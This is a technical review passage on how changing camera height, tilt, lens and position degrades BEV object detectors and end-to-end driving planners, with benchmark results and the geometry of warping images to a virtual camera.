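GUP Net and DEVIANT take one image as input. Surround-view networks also receive each camera's calibration, and *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) presented this design as suitable for arbitrary camera rigs. But calibration gives only the direction of the ray through each pixel, and the network still estimates the distance along that ray from what it has learned.

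Training on one rig does not push a network to learn how distance depends on the calibration it receives, though in principle it could. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the rules $Z = 1{,}800/w$ and $Z = 1.8f/w$ return the same distance for every training image, so training cannot favour the second, which is the only one that works at other focal lengths. The rear camera of nuScenes adds a second focal length, but two are still not much to learn a general relationship from. *AeDet* (2022) argues that supplying the intrinsics to a depth network burdens it with modelling how image features, focal length and depth are related.

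BEVDepth, for example, receives the camera's intrinsics and estimates depth by assigning a probability to each of a series of distances. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*, found that these estimates still depended on the focal length of the training cameras. After training on nuScenes, the detector recognised vehicles in Waymo's images but placed them at the wrong distance.

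In the worked example, the camera is now 2.0 m high. The network is given this height but still assigns a distance of 37.5 m to the patch where the tyres meet the road. The calibrated ray through that patch drops 4 cm per metre, so after 37.5 m it has dropped 1.5 m and is still half a metre above the road. This height error ought to be a warning, but Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Generalizable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection via Perspective Rendering* that most of these detectors discard height when they fill the BEV grid. The car is therefore placed in a grid cell 12.5 m too near.

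BEVFormer does not estimate depth explicitly, but it faces the same ambiguity. All grid cells along one ray collect their features from the same part of the image, so the network has to decide from appearance which of them contains the car. *BEVHeight++* (2023), which comes from research on roadside cameras, rotated the images slightly and updated the extrinsics to match. BEVFormer's accuracy in detecting vehicles fell from 50.7% to 16.4%, even though its calibration was correct. Roadside cameras look down from above, so the drop may be different for cameras mounted on a vehicle. Correctly computed position embeddings did not prevent the problem in Hashimoto and colleagues' planner either.

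A change in camera height can also introduce unfamiliar features. A camera on a truck captures the roofs of cars, which hardly ever appear in images taken at bumper height. The texture of the road also changes. Kuang and colleagues note that the distance of the road increases more slowly from one image row to the next when the camera is higher, and that a network trained at one height overfits to the rate of increase at that height. At a distance of 50 m, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one row covers 1.7 m of road from a height of 1.5 m and 1.25 m from a height of 2.0 m.

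It is harder to say how much of the failure comes from the features and how much from the depth. Lu and colleagues observe that detectors which only mark objects in the image transfer to new datasets much better than those which locate them in space, and they attribute the gap mainly to wrong depth. This suggests that networks usually still recognise the car. Lu and colleagues also describe the position error as the sum of two parts, one from the network that extracts image features and one from the network that processes the BEV grid. Both parts arise from training on too few viewpoints, so correcting depth alone may not remove the error from the BEV network.

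The second network has learned what the grid looks like when one rig fills it. In nuScenes, a car in one of the narrow strips where camera views overlap contributes features from two images, and the strips always lie in the same directions. On another rig, the strips lie elsewhere or are missing. The two images may also give different distances for the same car. T4's front camera is 1.95 m high and its side cameras are 1.72 m high. A network that applied contact rows learned at 1.5 m would place a car 20 m away at 15.4 m in the front image and 17.4 m in the side image, before accounting for the 18° tilt of the side cameras. The grid then contains two faint cars two metres apart, and the detector may report one, both or neither, depending on the fusion network.

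### From a wrong distance to a wrong manoeuvre

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) approaches a stationary queue 50 m ahead. Steady braking at $v^2/2Z$, or 4 m/s², would stop it just in time. If the queue seems only 37.5 m away because the camera is higher than the one used in training, the vehicle brakes at 5.3 m/s² instead. Braking this hard is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind.

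Overestimating the distance is more dangerous. If the training camera was 2.0 m high and the new one is at 1.5 m, the queue seems 67 m away and the vehicle brakes at only 3 m/s². It recalculates with each new image, which helps because the error in metres shrinks as the gap closes. But the estimate is always a third too long, so the vehicle brakes too gently at first and has to brake harder later. Five metres from the queue, it is still travelling at 8.4 m/s instead of 6.3 and would need to brake at 7.1 m/s² to stop in time.

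Some distance errors do not affect the estimated time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. If a network overestimates all distances by a third, the closing speed it derives from successive distances is also a third too high, and the two errors cancel. Errors from camera tilt change with distance, so they do not cancel.

Tilt also depends on how the vehicle is moving. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) lists acceleration, braking and cornering as causes of changing camera angles, and puts the distance error from a 2° pitch at more than 10% at typical following distances. When a vehicle brakes, its nose dips and the camera tilts down, which by the contact-row formula makes the car ahead seem farther away. If the controller responds by easing off the brake, the nose rises, the car ahead seems nearer, and the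 controller brakes harder. A network may have learned to compensate for its training vehicle's dip, but a vehicle with different suspension can dip by a different amount.

An error in the camera's heading can make the vehicle drive off centre in its lane. If the camera points 1° further to one side than the system assumes, and the vehicle steers towards the lane centre 20 m ahead, the system misplaces that target by 0.35 m. The vehicle drifts sideways until the target seems straight ahead, then continues parallel to the lane, 0.35 m off centre. With a target 50 m ahead, the offset would be 0.87 m.

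With this simple controller, the error grows and then levels off. With a learned planner, it may not level off. The planner's training data come mostly from drivers who kept to the middle of the lane, so once the car has drifted, its images come from an unfamiliar position as well as an unfamiliar camera. If this makes the planner's next path worse, the next image will differ even more from the training data.

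## How much performance is lost when only the cameras change?

In experiments that change only the cameras and keep the scene fixed, networks lose between almost none and almost all of their accuracy, depending on the network and the camera change. Ordinary recordings cannot isolate this loss because two vehicles on the same road never meet exactly the same traffic. Researchers have therefore replayed simulated scenes with different cameras or rendered recorded scenes from new camera positions.

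### Fourteen rigs and the same traffic

Bader and colleagues' benchmark isolates the effect of the cameras most strictly. Five of its 14 rigs are copies of the base SUV with a single change: ten cameras, six cameras, a different field of view, turned cameras or shifted ones. The other nine differ in several ways at once, as real vehicles do. The researchers trained four detectors on one rig at a time and tested each on the other rigs.

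The four models were BEVDet, PETR, BEVFusion and Fast-BEV. BEVFusion normally combines cameras with lidar, but here it used only cameras. It lifts image features into the BEV grid much as BEVDet does, while Fast-BEV projects them into a 3D grid of small cells (voxels). All four were compact versions that worked on images 576 to 800 pixels wide.

The results for each detector form a transfer matrix. Each row is a training rig, each column is a test rig, and each cell holds the relative gap Δ. The nine varied rigs give 72 transfers, plus nine diagonal cells where the training and test rigs are the same.

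BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR failed almost completely when the test rig had a field of view that was not in their training data. The two distance formulas from the previous section make this plausible. If the 65° lens were replaced by the 120° lens and a network did not adjust for the change, both formulas would place a car 20 m away at 54 m. That is an error of 34 m, and nuScenes-style scoring allows at most 4 m. Raising the camera, by contrast, does not change the size cue.

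Fast-BEV did not collapse with a new field of view, as some other detectors did, but its performance dropped about as heavily as PETR's on two of the more complex rigs. BEVDet and BEVFusion transferred better after training on rigs whose cameras differ strongly from one another, which suggests that variety within a single rig is enough to help.

Part of that benefit may come from the formula, since Δ also counts differences in difficulty between rigs. BEVFusion's mAP on its own training rig averaged 0.163, with a spread of ±0.052 between rigs. If it moved from a rig where it scores 0.215 to one where a detector trained there scores 0.111, and matched that detector, Δ would still show a 48% loss. In the other direction, Δ would understate the loss, because a detector trained on a more difficult rig starts from a lower score.

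All the scores are low, even on the training rig, where BEVDet averaged 0.155 mAP, PETR 0.149 and Fast-BEV 0.090. At these scores the detectors miss or misplace most objects, and for Fast-BEV a drop of 0.02 mAP is a 22% gap. This matters little for the near-total collapses, but it makes the moderate gaps less certain. A stronger detector could lose more, because it has learned its training rig more thoroughly, or it could lose less.

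### Predicting the loss from calibration data

Training and testing detectors on every pair of rigs takes a lot of compute. Bader and colleagues therefore designed Rig Contrastive Distance (RigCD) to predict from calibration data alone which changes of rig would be hardest for a detector. It requires no images or trained network.

The calculation starts with four differences between two rigs: in camera position, in orientation, in field of view (together with the overlap between views) and in the number of cameras. The weights $\lambda_t$, $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_f$ scale the differences in position, orientation and field of view. A further parameter, $\alpha$, balances these against the number of cameras, which drops out of the measure at $\alpha = 1$. The predicted loss is proportional to the result:

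$$\widehat\Delta(A\to B)=K\cdot\mathrm{RigCD}(A,B;\alpha,\lambda)$$

The researchers fitted $K$, $\alpha$ and the weights to the losses they had measured among the base SUV and its five copies. They then ranked transfers between the more varied rigs by predicted loss, and compared this ranking with the measured one. Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement as

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

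where $n$ is the number of transfers and $d_i$ is the difference between a transfer's predicted and measured rank. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. With five transfers, $\rho$ would be 0.8 if two pairs of neighbours had swapped places.

On the varied rigs, the correlation was 0.72 for BEVDet, 0.73 for BEVFusion and 0.80 for PETR, compared with 0.87, 0.91 and 0.98 on the rigs used for fitting. A manufacturer could use such a measure to guess which of several planned vehicles will lose the most accuracy, but not to determine how much it will lose. Bader and colleagues call the prediction of absolute mAP somewhat unstable.

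For Fast-BEV, the correlation was only 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The researchers conclude that geometry explains this detector's behaviour poorly. But its fitted $K$ and all three weights are exactly 1.000, which look like starting values that the fitting procedure never changed. When the researchers fitted one set of weights to all four detectors together, Fast-BEV's correlation rose to 0.59. The low correlation is therefore probably due more to the fit than to the detector.

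### Does camera position matter most?

Bader and colleagues conclude from the fitted weights that changes in camera position cause most of the loss, followed by changes in orientation and then field of view. For BEVDet, the weights are 2.43 for position ($\lambda_t$), 0.35 for orientation ($\lambda_r$) and 0.23 for field of view ($\lambda_f$). The weights for BEVFusion and PETR follow the same order.

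These weights multiply quantities in different units, such as lengths for position differences and angles for orientation differences, so their sizes are not comparable. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres would make $\lambda_t$ a hundred times smaller and leave every prediction unchanged. For example, PETR's field-of-view weight is the smallest of all, at 0.11, yet PETR is one of the detectors that collapsed when the field of view changed.

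A better test is to remove one term at a time and see how much worse the ranking becomes. The researchers did this too, with the following rank correlations on the varied rigs:

| Detector | All terms | Without position | Without orientation | Without field of view | Without number of cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| BEVFusion | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
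| PETR | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Fast-BEV | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

For BEVDet and BEVFusion, the ranking depends heavily on field of view and hardly at all on position. The claim about position holds only for PETR. For Fast-BEV, leaving out field of view improves the ranking from useless to fairly good, which is consistent with Fast-BEV not being on the list of collapses.

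A weakness of this test is that several properties change together across the varied rigs, so one term can stand in for another. Removing the field-of-view term barely worsens PETR's ranking, perhaps because the rigs with unusual lenses also have unusual camera positions. Orientation and camera count may look unimportant for the same reason, or because these rigs don't differ enough in them.

### Real streets from other camera positions

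Tests on simulated images don't show whether networks lose as much performance on photographs of real streets. In *VR-Drive*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for planners from nuScenes. They reconstructed its test scenes in 3D with a method called OmniRe and rendered them from changed camera positions. Each sequence took more than eight hours to compute. After inspecting the images, they dropped four of the 150 sequences for poor quality.

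The five camera changes are a pitch of +5°, a pitch of −10°, a rise of 1.0 m, a drop of 0.7 m, and a forward shift of 1.0 m. Cho and colleagues based these on *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2023), in which reducing the pitch by 10° lowered a mapping network's overlap with the true map by 17%. All the planners in the table below were trained only on images from the original nuScenes cameras. Hashimoto and colleagues, who built their own planner on World4Drive, added the World4Drive column. Each cell gives the L2 error in metres, then the collision rate as a percentage.

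| Cameras | AD-MLP (no images) | BEV-Planner | VAD | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive | World4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.22 | 0.72 / 0.22 | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.08 | 0.48 / 0.26 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.68 / 0.28 | 0.66 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.83 / 0.48 |
| Pitch −10° | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.54 / 0.76 | 1.02 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.36 |
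| 1.0 m higher | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.57 / 0.29 | 0.73 / 0.47 | 0.87 / 0.54 | 1.46 / 0.81 | 1.06 / 1.29 |
| 0.7 m lower | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.22 | 1.01 / 0.30 | 1.21 / 0.20 | 5.01 / 5.44 |
| 1.0 m forward | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.26 | 1.27 / 0.31 | 1.57 / 0.41 | 7.10 / 6.40 |

DiffusionDrive's L2 error almost triples when the cameras move forward by a metre, and its collision rate rises fivefold. Cho and colleagues also show a case with lowered cameras in which DiffusionDrive fails to detect the vehicles waiting at a traffic light and plans a path into the one in front. Their own planner, VR-Drive, which they trained on rendered viewpoints, had an L2 error between 0.60 and 0.72 m across the camera changes they tested.

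DiffusionDrive's L2 error at the three-second horizon grows from 0.90 m to 2.30 m. How serious this is depends on the direction of the error, which L2 does not record. At 10 m/s the vehicle covers 30 m in three seconds, so an error of 2.30 m along the direction of travel would mean a speed error of about 8%, while the same error sideways would put the vehicle well into the next lane.

VAD looks far more robust when measured by L2 error, which changes by at most 0.04 m in four of the five conditions, although it starts from the highest error in the table. Its BEV encoder follows BEVFormer, the type of design that *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* also found most robust. But VAD's collision rate more than doubles when the cameras are a metre higher, even though its L2 error rises by only 0.01 m, and the −10° pitch worsens both measures.

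Three of the planners lose the most performance when the camera is moved forward, which is odd. Moving a level camera forward changes neither its height nor its focal length, so the contact-row formula still gives the right distance from the camera, and the calibration accounts for the extra metre. Even a planner that ignored the new calibration would misplace objects by only about one metre, but World4Drive's path was off by seven metres.

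Hashimoto and colleagues' own planner also failed here, with an error of 6.61 m. To confirm that its position embeddings were the cause, they kept the images unchanged but computed the embeddings from the old camera positions. This reduced the error only to 5.62 m when done for the front and rear cameras, but to 1.30 m for the four side cameras and 0.51 m for all six. The error with the original cameras was 0.49 m. The planner thus worked much better with calibration that was wrong by a metre than with correct calibration, because the wrong calibration produced embeddings like those it had been trained on. PETR, which uses similar embeddings, is also the detector whose losses in the simulator depended most on camera position.

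### The planner without images

AD-MLP uses only the vehicle's own motion as input, so camera changes cannot affect it, and its L2 error is the lowest in every row. Over three seconds, a vehicle mostly continues its current motion, so a planner can end up close to the recorded path just by extending that motion.

This matters for camera tests because a planner can appear robust by making little use of its cameras. BEV-Planner receives the vehicle's motion as well as the images, and its L2 error stays between 0.54 and 0.59 m whatever happens to the cameras. At a pitch of −10°, the error even improves slightly, while the collision rate climbs from 0.22% to 0.76%. (Hashimoto and colleagues list BEV-Planner as working without images, like AD-MLP, but then its scores could not change with the cameras.)

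The collision rate is more informative, since avoiding other vehicles usually requires seeing them. With the original cameras, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive collide less than half as often as AD-MLP. After four of the five camera changes, both collide more often than AD-MLP, so for these two planners the images from the changed cameras were worse than having none. However, the rates are small fractions of a per cent and are based on few collisions. The vehicles in the recording also don't react to the planned path.

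### Is the rendering to blame?

The scores for changed cameras come from rendered images and those for the original cameras from photographs, so some of the loss could be due to blurred or distorted rendering. A moved camera sees surfaces that were hidden from the original one, such as the far side of a parked car. The reconstruction has to fill these in from other moments of the drive or generate them without any image to work from. Turning a camera in place brings in areas outside the original frame, though it reveals nothing behind objects. The nuScenes front camera spans about 40° vertically, so after a 10° tilt, about a quarter of the image's height shows areas the original camera didn't capture in that frame.

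Cho and colleagues' comparison does not include the obvious control, which would be to render the scenes from the original camera positions and see whether the planners' scores drop.

Hashimoto and colleagues' test of the embeddings partly makes up for this. Their planner's error fell from 6.61 m to 0.51 m on the same rendered images, so rendering can account for only a few centimetres of error in that case. VAD's error of 0.71 m on the forward images also suggests that rendering has little effect. Both results are open-loop, though, and poor images may barely affect a planner that relies heavily on the vehicle's own motion. For DiffusionDrive and the raised or lowered cameras, nobody has separated the effect of rendering from that of the camera change.

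### Closed-loop results

A simulator avoids the rendering problem because it draws every viewpoint equally well. Cho and colleagues also tested planners in the CARLA simulator, on a fifth of the short routes in its Town05 map, with the same five camera changes. The table gives the driving scores, out of 100. The baseline is VR-Drive's planner without the additions meant to make it robust.

| Planner | Original | Pitch +5° | Pitch −10° | 1.0 m higher | 0.7 m lower | 1.0 m forward |
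|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 92.73 | 70.33 | 4.65 | 88.51 | 0.00 | 91.11 |
| Baseline | 76.47 | 69.41 | 45.65 | 48.67 | 41.59 | 35.95 |
| ST-P3 | 44.24 | 41.00 | 23.85 | 25.83 | 28.60 | 32.06 |
| BEV-Planner | 17.25 | 7.30 | 7.74 | 8.51 | 7.69 | 7.75 |
| AD-MLP (no images) | 13.59 | 13.59 | 13.59 | 13.59 | 13.59 | 13.59 |

An open-loop test alone would not have revealed two of the planners' weaknesses. AD-MLP has the lowest L2 error but drives worst with the original cameras. BEV-Planner loses more than half of its driving score after every camera change, although its L2 error stayed almost the same.

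The baseline loses the most performance when the cameras move forward, as SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive did on the rendered images. Poor reconstruction cannot explain the baseline's loss, so the camera change probably caused theirs too. ST-P3 still completes every route with every camera setting, so its lower scores come entirely from additional infractions. This may be more worrying for a passenger than an unfinished route, because the vehicle keeps driving.

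TCP, by contrast, tolerates cameras that are higher or further forward, but completes none of its route when they are 0.7 m lower. The lowered camera may have had part of the vehicle's body in view, which can easily happen in a simulator. Misjudged distance is an unlikely reason, since a lower camera makes things seem farther away and should make a planner drive less cautiously.

The exact scores may not be reliable. VR-Drive scored 84.04 with the original cameras and 98.44 with cameras a metre higher, and there is no good reason for it to drive better from a height it was not built for. Chance or the peculiarities of a few routes can apparently shift a score by 14 points. TCP's four-point loss with higher cameras could have the same causes, but the falls to 4.65 and 0.00 are far too large for that.

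*On Camera and LiDAR Positions in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Stelzer, Pirklbauer and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when sensor positions differ between training and driving. It appeared a year before the work that Cho and colleagues describe as the first on changed camera viewpoints in end-to-end driving for real-world use. Stelzer, Pirklbauer and colleagues used TransFuser, a planner that merges camera images and a top-down lidar view inside the network. They moved three forward-facing cameras and a lidar between four configurations in CARLA.

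CARLA's traffic does not repeat exactly between runs, so Stelzer and colleagues recorded the data for all four configurations in a single run to train the planners on the same scenes.

Every performance measure fell when the sensor positions in the test differed from those in training. Planners trained on a mixture of positions recovered much of the lost infraction score, so they hit fewer things and broke fewer rules than planners whose training and test positions differed. The reported recovery does not cover how far the vehicles got.

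Even when the training and test positions matched, sensors near the rear-view mirror or just above it gave better driving scores than sensors at the centre of the roof or at the very high baseline position, which the researchers call impractical. The baseline may be TransFuser's usual mounting, which *Supplementary Material for TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) lists as 2.3 m above the ground for the cameras and 2.5 m for the lidar. When a planner trained with sensors on the roof is tested with sensors near the mirror, its score therefore combines the benefit of a better view with the loss from an unfamiliar one.

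The experiment cannot show how much of the loss the cameras caused, because the lidar moved too. A lidar in a new place has different blind spots and receives different returns from the same car, so TransFuser's top-down view differs from the one it was trained on. The study is good evidence that mismatched sensors harm closed-loop driving, but only indirect evidence about the effect of cameras alone.

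### From these tests to real cars

Bader and colleagues' simulator comes closest to an actual change of vehicle, since most of its rigs change the position, angle, lens and number of cameras together. But its images have no lens distortion and no differences in colour or exposure between sensors, and the study tests only detection. The drop in mAP doesn't measure how much worse a vehicle would drive, because a planner may cope with a parked car that appears half a metre too near but fail because of a single missed pedestrian.

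The VR-Drive benchmark uses real streets and planners that perform at their published level, but it changes only one camera property at a time. Height and focal length multiply each other's effect in the image, as the nuScenes and Waymo cameras showed, so adding up the losses from separate tests could underestimate the loss from a real move between vehicles. The benchmark's one-metre shift of the whole rig is also large compared with the 20 cm lengthwise difference between the front cameras in the datasets compared earlier, though a windscreen camera and a bumper camera can easily be a metre or more apart.

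The results do not support a general ranking of camera changes. When the cameras are raised by a metre, TCP loses about four points and Cho and colleagues' baseline loses almost 28. The most harmful change is field of view for BEVDet, position for PETR, and pitch for VAD. A manufacturer would therefore have to test its own network rather than rely on a percentage from one of these studies.

A more direct test would mount two camera rigs on the same real car and record with both at once, so that they capture the same street and traffic through real lenses, without rendering. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* recorded simultaneously with an SUV rig and a subcompact rig, but in the CARLA simulator. On a real car, the bodywork would limit how far apart the two rigs could be, so recording from a truck's viewpoint would require a frame on the roof.

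The planner tests also did not vary the lens. Cho and colleagues changed only the camera's pitch, height and forward position, and Stelzer and colleagues changed only the sensors' positions. Neither study therefore tested closed-loop driving under the lens change that made three of four detectors collapse in Bader and colleagues' simulator.

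## What can warping the image to a standard camera correct?

The lens change that made three detectors fail in the simulator is one of the easiest camera changes to undo. Given the intrinsics of both cameras, software can rescale the new image so that a car 20 m ahead appears as large as it did in the training images. A camera mounted half a metre higher is much harder to correct for, because the amount each pixel has to move depends on the distance to the object it shows.

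**Geometric normalisation** uses calibration to convert images, or the distances predicted from them, to those of one standard camera. The standard camera is a **virtual camera**, which no vehicle has to carry because a matrix $K'$, an orientation and a position define it completely. **Preprocessing** is the part of geometric normalisation that changes the image before the network receives it. After preprocessing, the network must use the virtual camera's calibration instead of the real camera's, or it will place features along the wrong rays.

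### Lens and image size

Suppose the camera keeps its position and orientation and only the lens or the image size changes. With $x$ for the pixel $(u,v,1)$, the ray through that pixel has the direction $K^{-1}x$. The virtual camera records the same ray at

$$x' \sim K'K^{-1}x$$

where $\sim$ means equal after division by the third component. Written out for the columns, this is

$$u' = c_x' + \frac{f_x'}{f_x}(u-c_x)$$

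so the whole correction consists of resizing the image by $f'/f$ and then cropping it or adding a border. Distance does not appear in the formula. The correction is therefore exact for every ray that both cameras capture, apart from a slight blur from interpolating between pixels.

The same step can also correct lens distortion if the software works backwards from the output image. For each output pixel, it computes the ray, applies the real lens's distortion factor and $K$ to find the matching point in the original image, and reads the colour there. A lookup table can store these points in advance.

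Resizing can't add detail, however. Take two images 1,280 pixels wide, one from a 120° lens and one from a 60° lens. The middle 60° of the wide image covers only 427 pixels, because

$$\frac{\tan 30^\circ}{\tan 60^\circ}=\frac13$$

Enlarging this crop to 1,280 pixels gives the car 20 m ahead the right height of 83 pixels, but the sensor recorded only 28 rows of it, so the car is in the right place but too blurred. How much the blur matters depends on the network's input size. PAVE's 120° images are 2,592 pixels wide, so their middle 60° still covers 864 pixels, and a network that shrinks its input to 704 pixels would lose no detail.

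An image with a narrower field of view than the virtual camera leaves part of the virtual image empty. A 60° image, for example, fills only the middle third of a 120° virtual camera's width. A 30° telephoto image converted to PAVE's 120° front camera would shrink to about 400 of the 2,592 pixels across and lose its long-range detail. Defining a separate virtual camera for each role makes more sense.

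Even among ordinary front cameras, no single standard field of view suits every camera. Every front camera in nuScenes, Lyft and Waymo could fill a virtual camera with Waymo's 50° view, but cropping the 80° images of Lyft's second fleet to 50° would keep only 56% of their width. Because that fleet's neighbouring cameras face 60° apart, the crop would also open 10° blind gaps between them. An 80° standard would avoid this but leave 44% of the width empty in every Waymo image. Kuang and colleagues also object that if resizing leaves images with different shapes, a processor can no longer handle them together in one batch.

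### Rotation

If the camera turns in place, the correction is still exact. Let $R$ now be the rotation from the real camera's axes to the virtual camera's. A point at depth $D$ has the real camera coordinates $P_c = D\,K^{-1}x$. Rotating them and projecting them with $K'$ gives

$$s'x' = K'RP_c = D\,K'RK^{-1}x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x' \sim K'RK^{-1}x$$

The depth multiplies all three components equally, so it cancels in the division. A rotation changes the angle at which each ray meets the image, and all points on a ray move together. The 3×3 matrix $K'RK^{-1}$ is a **homography**, a matrix that maps the pixels of one view to those of another.

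In the earlier example, a downward tilt of 1° put the tyres of a car 50 m away only 12.5 pixels below the expected horizon, and the contact-row formula returned about 120 m. The ray through that pixel is 0.7° below the camera's line of sight, which the tilt places 1.7° below the horizontal. The warp moves the tyres to 30 pixels below the expected horizon, where the formula returns the correct 50 m. The same matrix also corrects the image position of a car 10 m away, because the correction doesn't depend on distance.

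A rotation can't supply parts of the view that the real camera never captured. If T4's steeply tilted side cameras had the nuScenes lens, converting their images to a level virtual camera with the same lens would leave about 410 of 900 rows empty, and the roofs of nearby trucks would be missing. Giving the virtual camera a tilt halfway between the extremes of a fleet keeps the empty area smaller.

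Carmakers can also limit the angles mechanically. In a workshop procedure, Tesla (2023) tells technicians to check whether the front camera's pitch lies between two marked lines and to adjust it with a special wrench if it does not. One full turn of the wrench changes the pitch by 0.5° to 1.5°.

### A different camera position

After Waymo's image is rescaled to the nuScenes focal length, a point on the road 20 m ahead still appears 37 pixels lower than in the nuScenes image, because Waymo's camera is higher. Neither resizing nor rotation can remove this difference.

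If the virtual camera is somewhere else, a translation $t$ joins the rotation, and the point's new coordinates are $RP_c+t$. Projecting them and dividing by $D$ gives

$$x' \sim K'RK^{-1}x+\frac{K't}{D}$$

The first term is the homography from before. The second contains the depth $D$, which a single image and its calibration do not provide. When the camera shifts by $b$ across the line of sight, the second term moves a pixel by $fb/D$. With a focal length $f$ of 1,000 pixels, a half-metre shift moves an object 10 m away by 50 pixels and one 50 m away by 10 pixels. This is **parallax**, the shift of near objects against far ones when a camera changes position.

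A fixed warp can be correct for only one distance. Idiap's *Warp Calibration*, the documentation of a multi-camera recording system, therefore limits such a warp to subjects as far away as the calibration target was. To convert a whole street scene, software has to assume a surface on which the recorded points lie. Ziegler, in *Visual Computing in Automotive*, calls this surface proxy geometry, a canvas in the virtual world onto which the software projects the camera's image. For driving, the obvious surface is the road.

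**The road as a plane.** Let the plane consist of all points with $n^{\mathsf T}P_c = d$, where $n$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it and $d$ its distance from the camera. For these points $n^{\mathsf T}P_c/d$ equals 1, so multiplying $t$ by it changes nothing:

$$RP_c+t = \left(R+\frac{t\,n^{\mathsf T}}{d}\right)P_c \quad\Rightarrow\quad x' \sim K'\left(R+\frac{t\,n^{\mathsf T}}{d}\right)K^{-1}x$$

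The depth has dropped out again, and one homography converts the entire road surface. For a level camera at height $H$, $n$ points straight down and $d$ is $H$. If the virtual camera has the same lens and sits directly above at height $H'$, the formula reduces to a vertical stretch about the horizon:

$$v'-v_0 = \frac{H'}{H}(v-v_0)$$

Cars, pedestrians and traffic lights are not on the plane. A point at height $h$ above the road appears $f(H-h)/Z$ below the horizon in the real image, and the stretch multiplies this by $H'/H$. The virtual camera would have recorded it at $f(H'-h)/Z$. Subtracting the two leaves an error of

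$$\frac{f\,h\,(H'-H)}{H\,Z}$$

and for a higher virtual camera, the point ends up too high in the image by this amount. Without any warp, the error would be $f(H'-H)/Z$ for all points, whatever their height. The table compares the two for a real camera at 1.5 m, a virtual camera at 2.0 m and a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

| Height of the point above the road | No warp, 10 m away | Road warp, 10 m away | No warp, 50 m away | Road warp, 50 m away |
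|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m (tyre contact) | 50 px | 0 px | 10 px | 0 px |
| 1.0 m | 50 px | 33 px | 10 px | 7 px |
| 1.5 m (height of the real camera) | 50 px | 50 px | 10 px | 10 px |
| 5.0 m (traffic light) | 50 px | 167 px | 10 px | 33 px |

The ratio between the two errors is $h/H$, so the road warp reduces the error for points below the height of the real camera and increases it for points above. A hump in the road also counts as a small height. A 30 cm hump 50 m away causes an error of 2 pixels.

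The warp also changes the shape of objects. A car 1.5 m tall and 20 m away is 90 pixels wide and 75 pixels tall in the real image. After the stretch, its tyres touch the road in the correct row, but the car is 100 pixels tall and still 90 pixels wide. The warp would probably help a network like MonoDepth, which relied on the contact row and not on size. A detector that also uses the car's height would get conflicting cues, because the contact row would indicate a distance of 20 m and the height would indicate 15 m.

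Shifting the camera sideways produces a similar distortion. If the virtual camera is half a metre to one side, the foot of a post 10 m away moves by 50 pixels, as it should, but the part at camera height does not move, so the post leans by 18°.

**Forward shifts.** If the virtual camera is 1 m ahead of the real one, an object $Z$ metres from the real camera should appear larger by a factor of $Z/(Z-1)$. This factor is 1.25 at 5 m, 1.11 at 10 m and 1.02 at 50 m, so no single rescaling is right for all three distances. Enlarging the image by a factor of 1.11 is right for a car at 10 m, but a car at 50 m becomes 40 pixels wide when it should be 37. The size formula would then place that car 45 m from the virtual camera, when it is really 49 m away.

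A forward shift may not need a warp. If every camera on the vehicle moves forward by a metre, the images are the same as the old rig would have recorded with the vehicle a metre further on. Software can leave the images unchanged, pass the old camera positions to the network and shift its output by a metre. This would explain why Hashimoto and colleagues' planner recovered almost completely when they computed its embeddings from the old positions. The same method works for a sideways shift. It fails if the cameras' height changes, because the road does not rise with them, or if the cameras move relative to one another, as they do between a short car and a long one.

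**Hidden surfaces.** Even with perfect depth, a warp can only rearrange what the real camera recorded. A car 1.5 m tall hides all the road beyond it from a real camera at the same height. If the far edge of the car's roof is 12.5 m away, a virtual camera at 2.0 m would see the road again from 50 m onwards, including the feet of a pedestrian standing there. The warp cannot reproduce the feet because the real image does not contain them.

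### Cylinders and spheres

Flat images are a poor standard for very wide lenses. OpenCV's standard model shares the pinhole model's limit of less than 180°, as Imatest's *geometric camera models* lists, and flat images become impractical well before that. With a focal length of 400 pixels, a flat image spanning 170° would be about 9,100 pixels wide. Wrapped around a cylinder, the same view needs only about 1,200:

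$$u' = c_x'+f\arctan\frac{X_c}{Z_c},\qquad v' = c_y'+\frac{f\,Y_c}{\sqrt{X_c^2+Z_c^2}}$$

A spherical image also replaces the row formula with an angle, so that it can reach straight up and down.

When the image is projected onto a cylinder with a vertical axis, turning the camera sideways only shifts the image, and an object moving around the vehicle at a constant distance keeps its size. In a flat image, a small object 60° off the line of sight appears four times as wide and twice as tall as it would straight ahead at the same distance. However, the cylindrical image turns straight kerbs and lane lines into curves.

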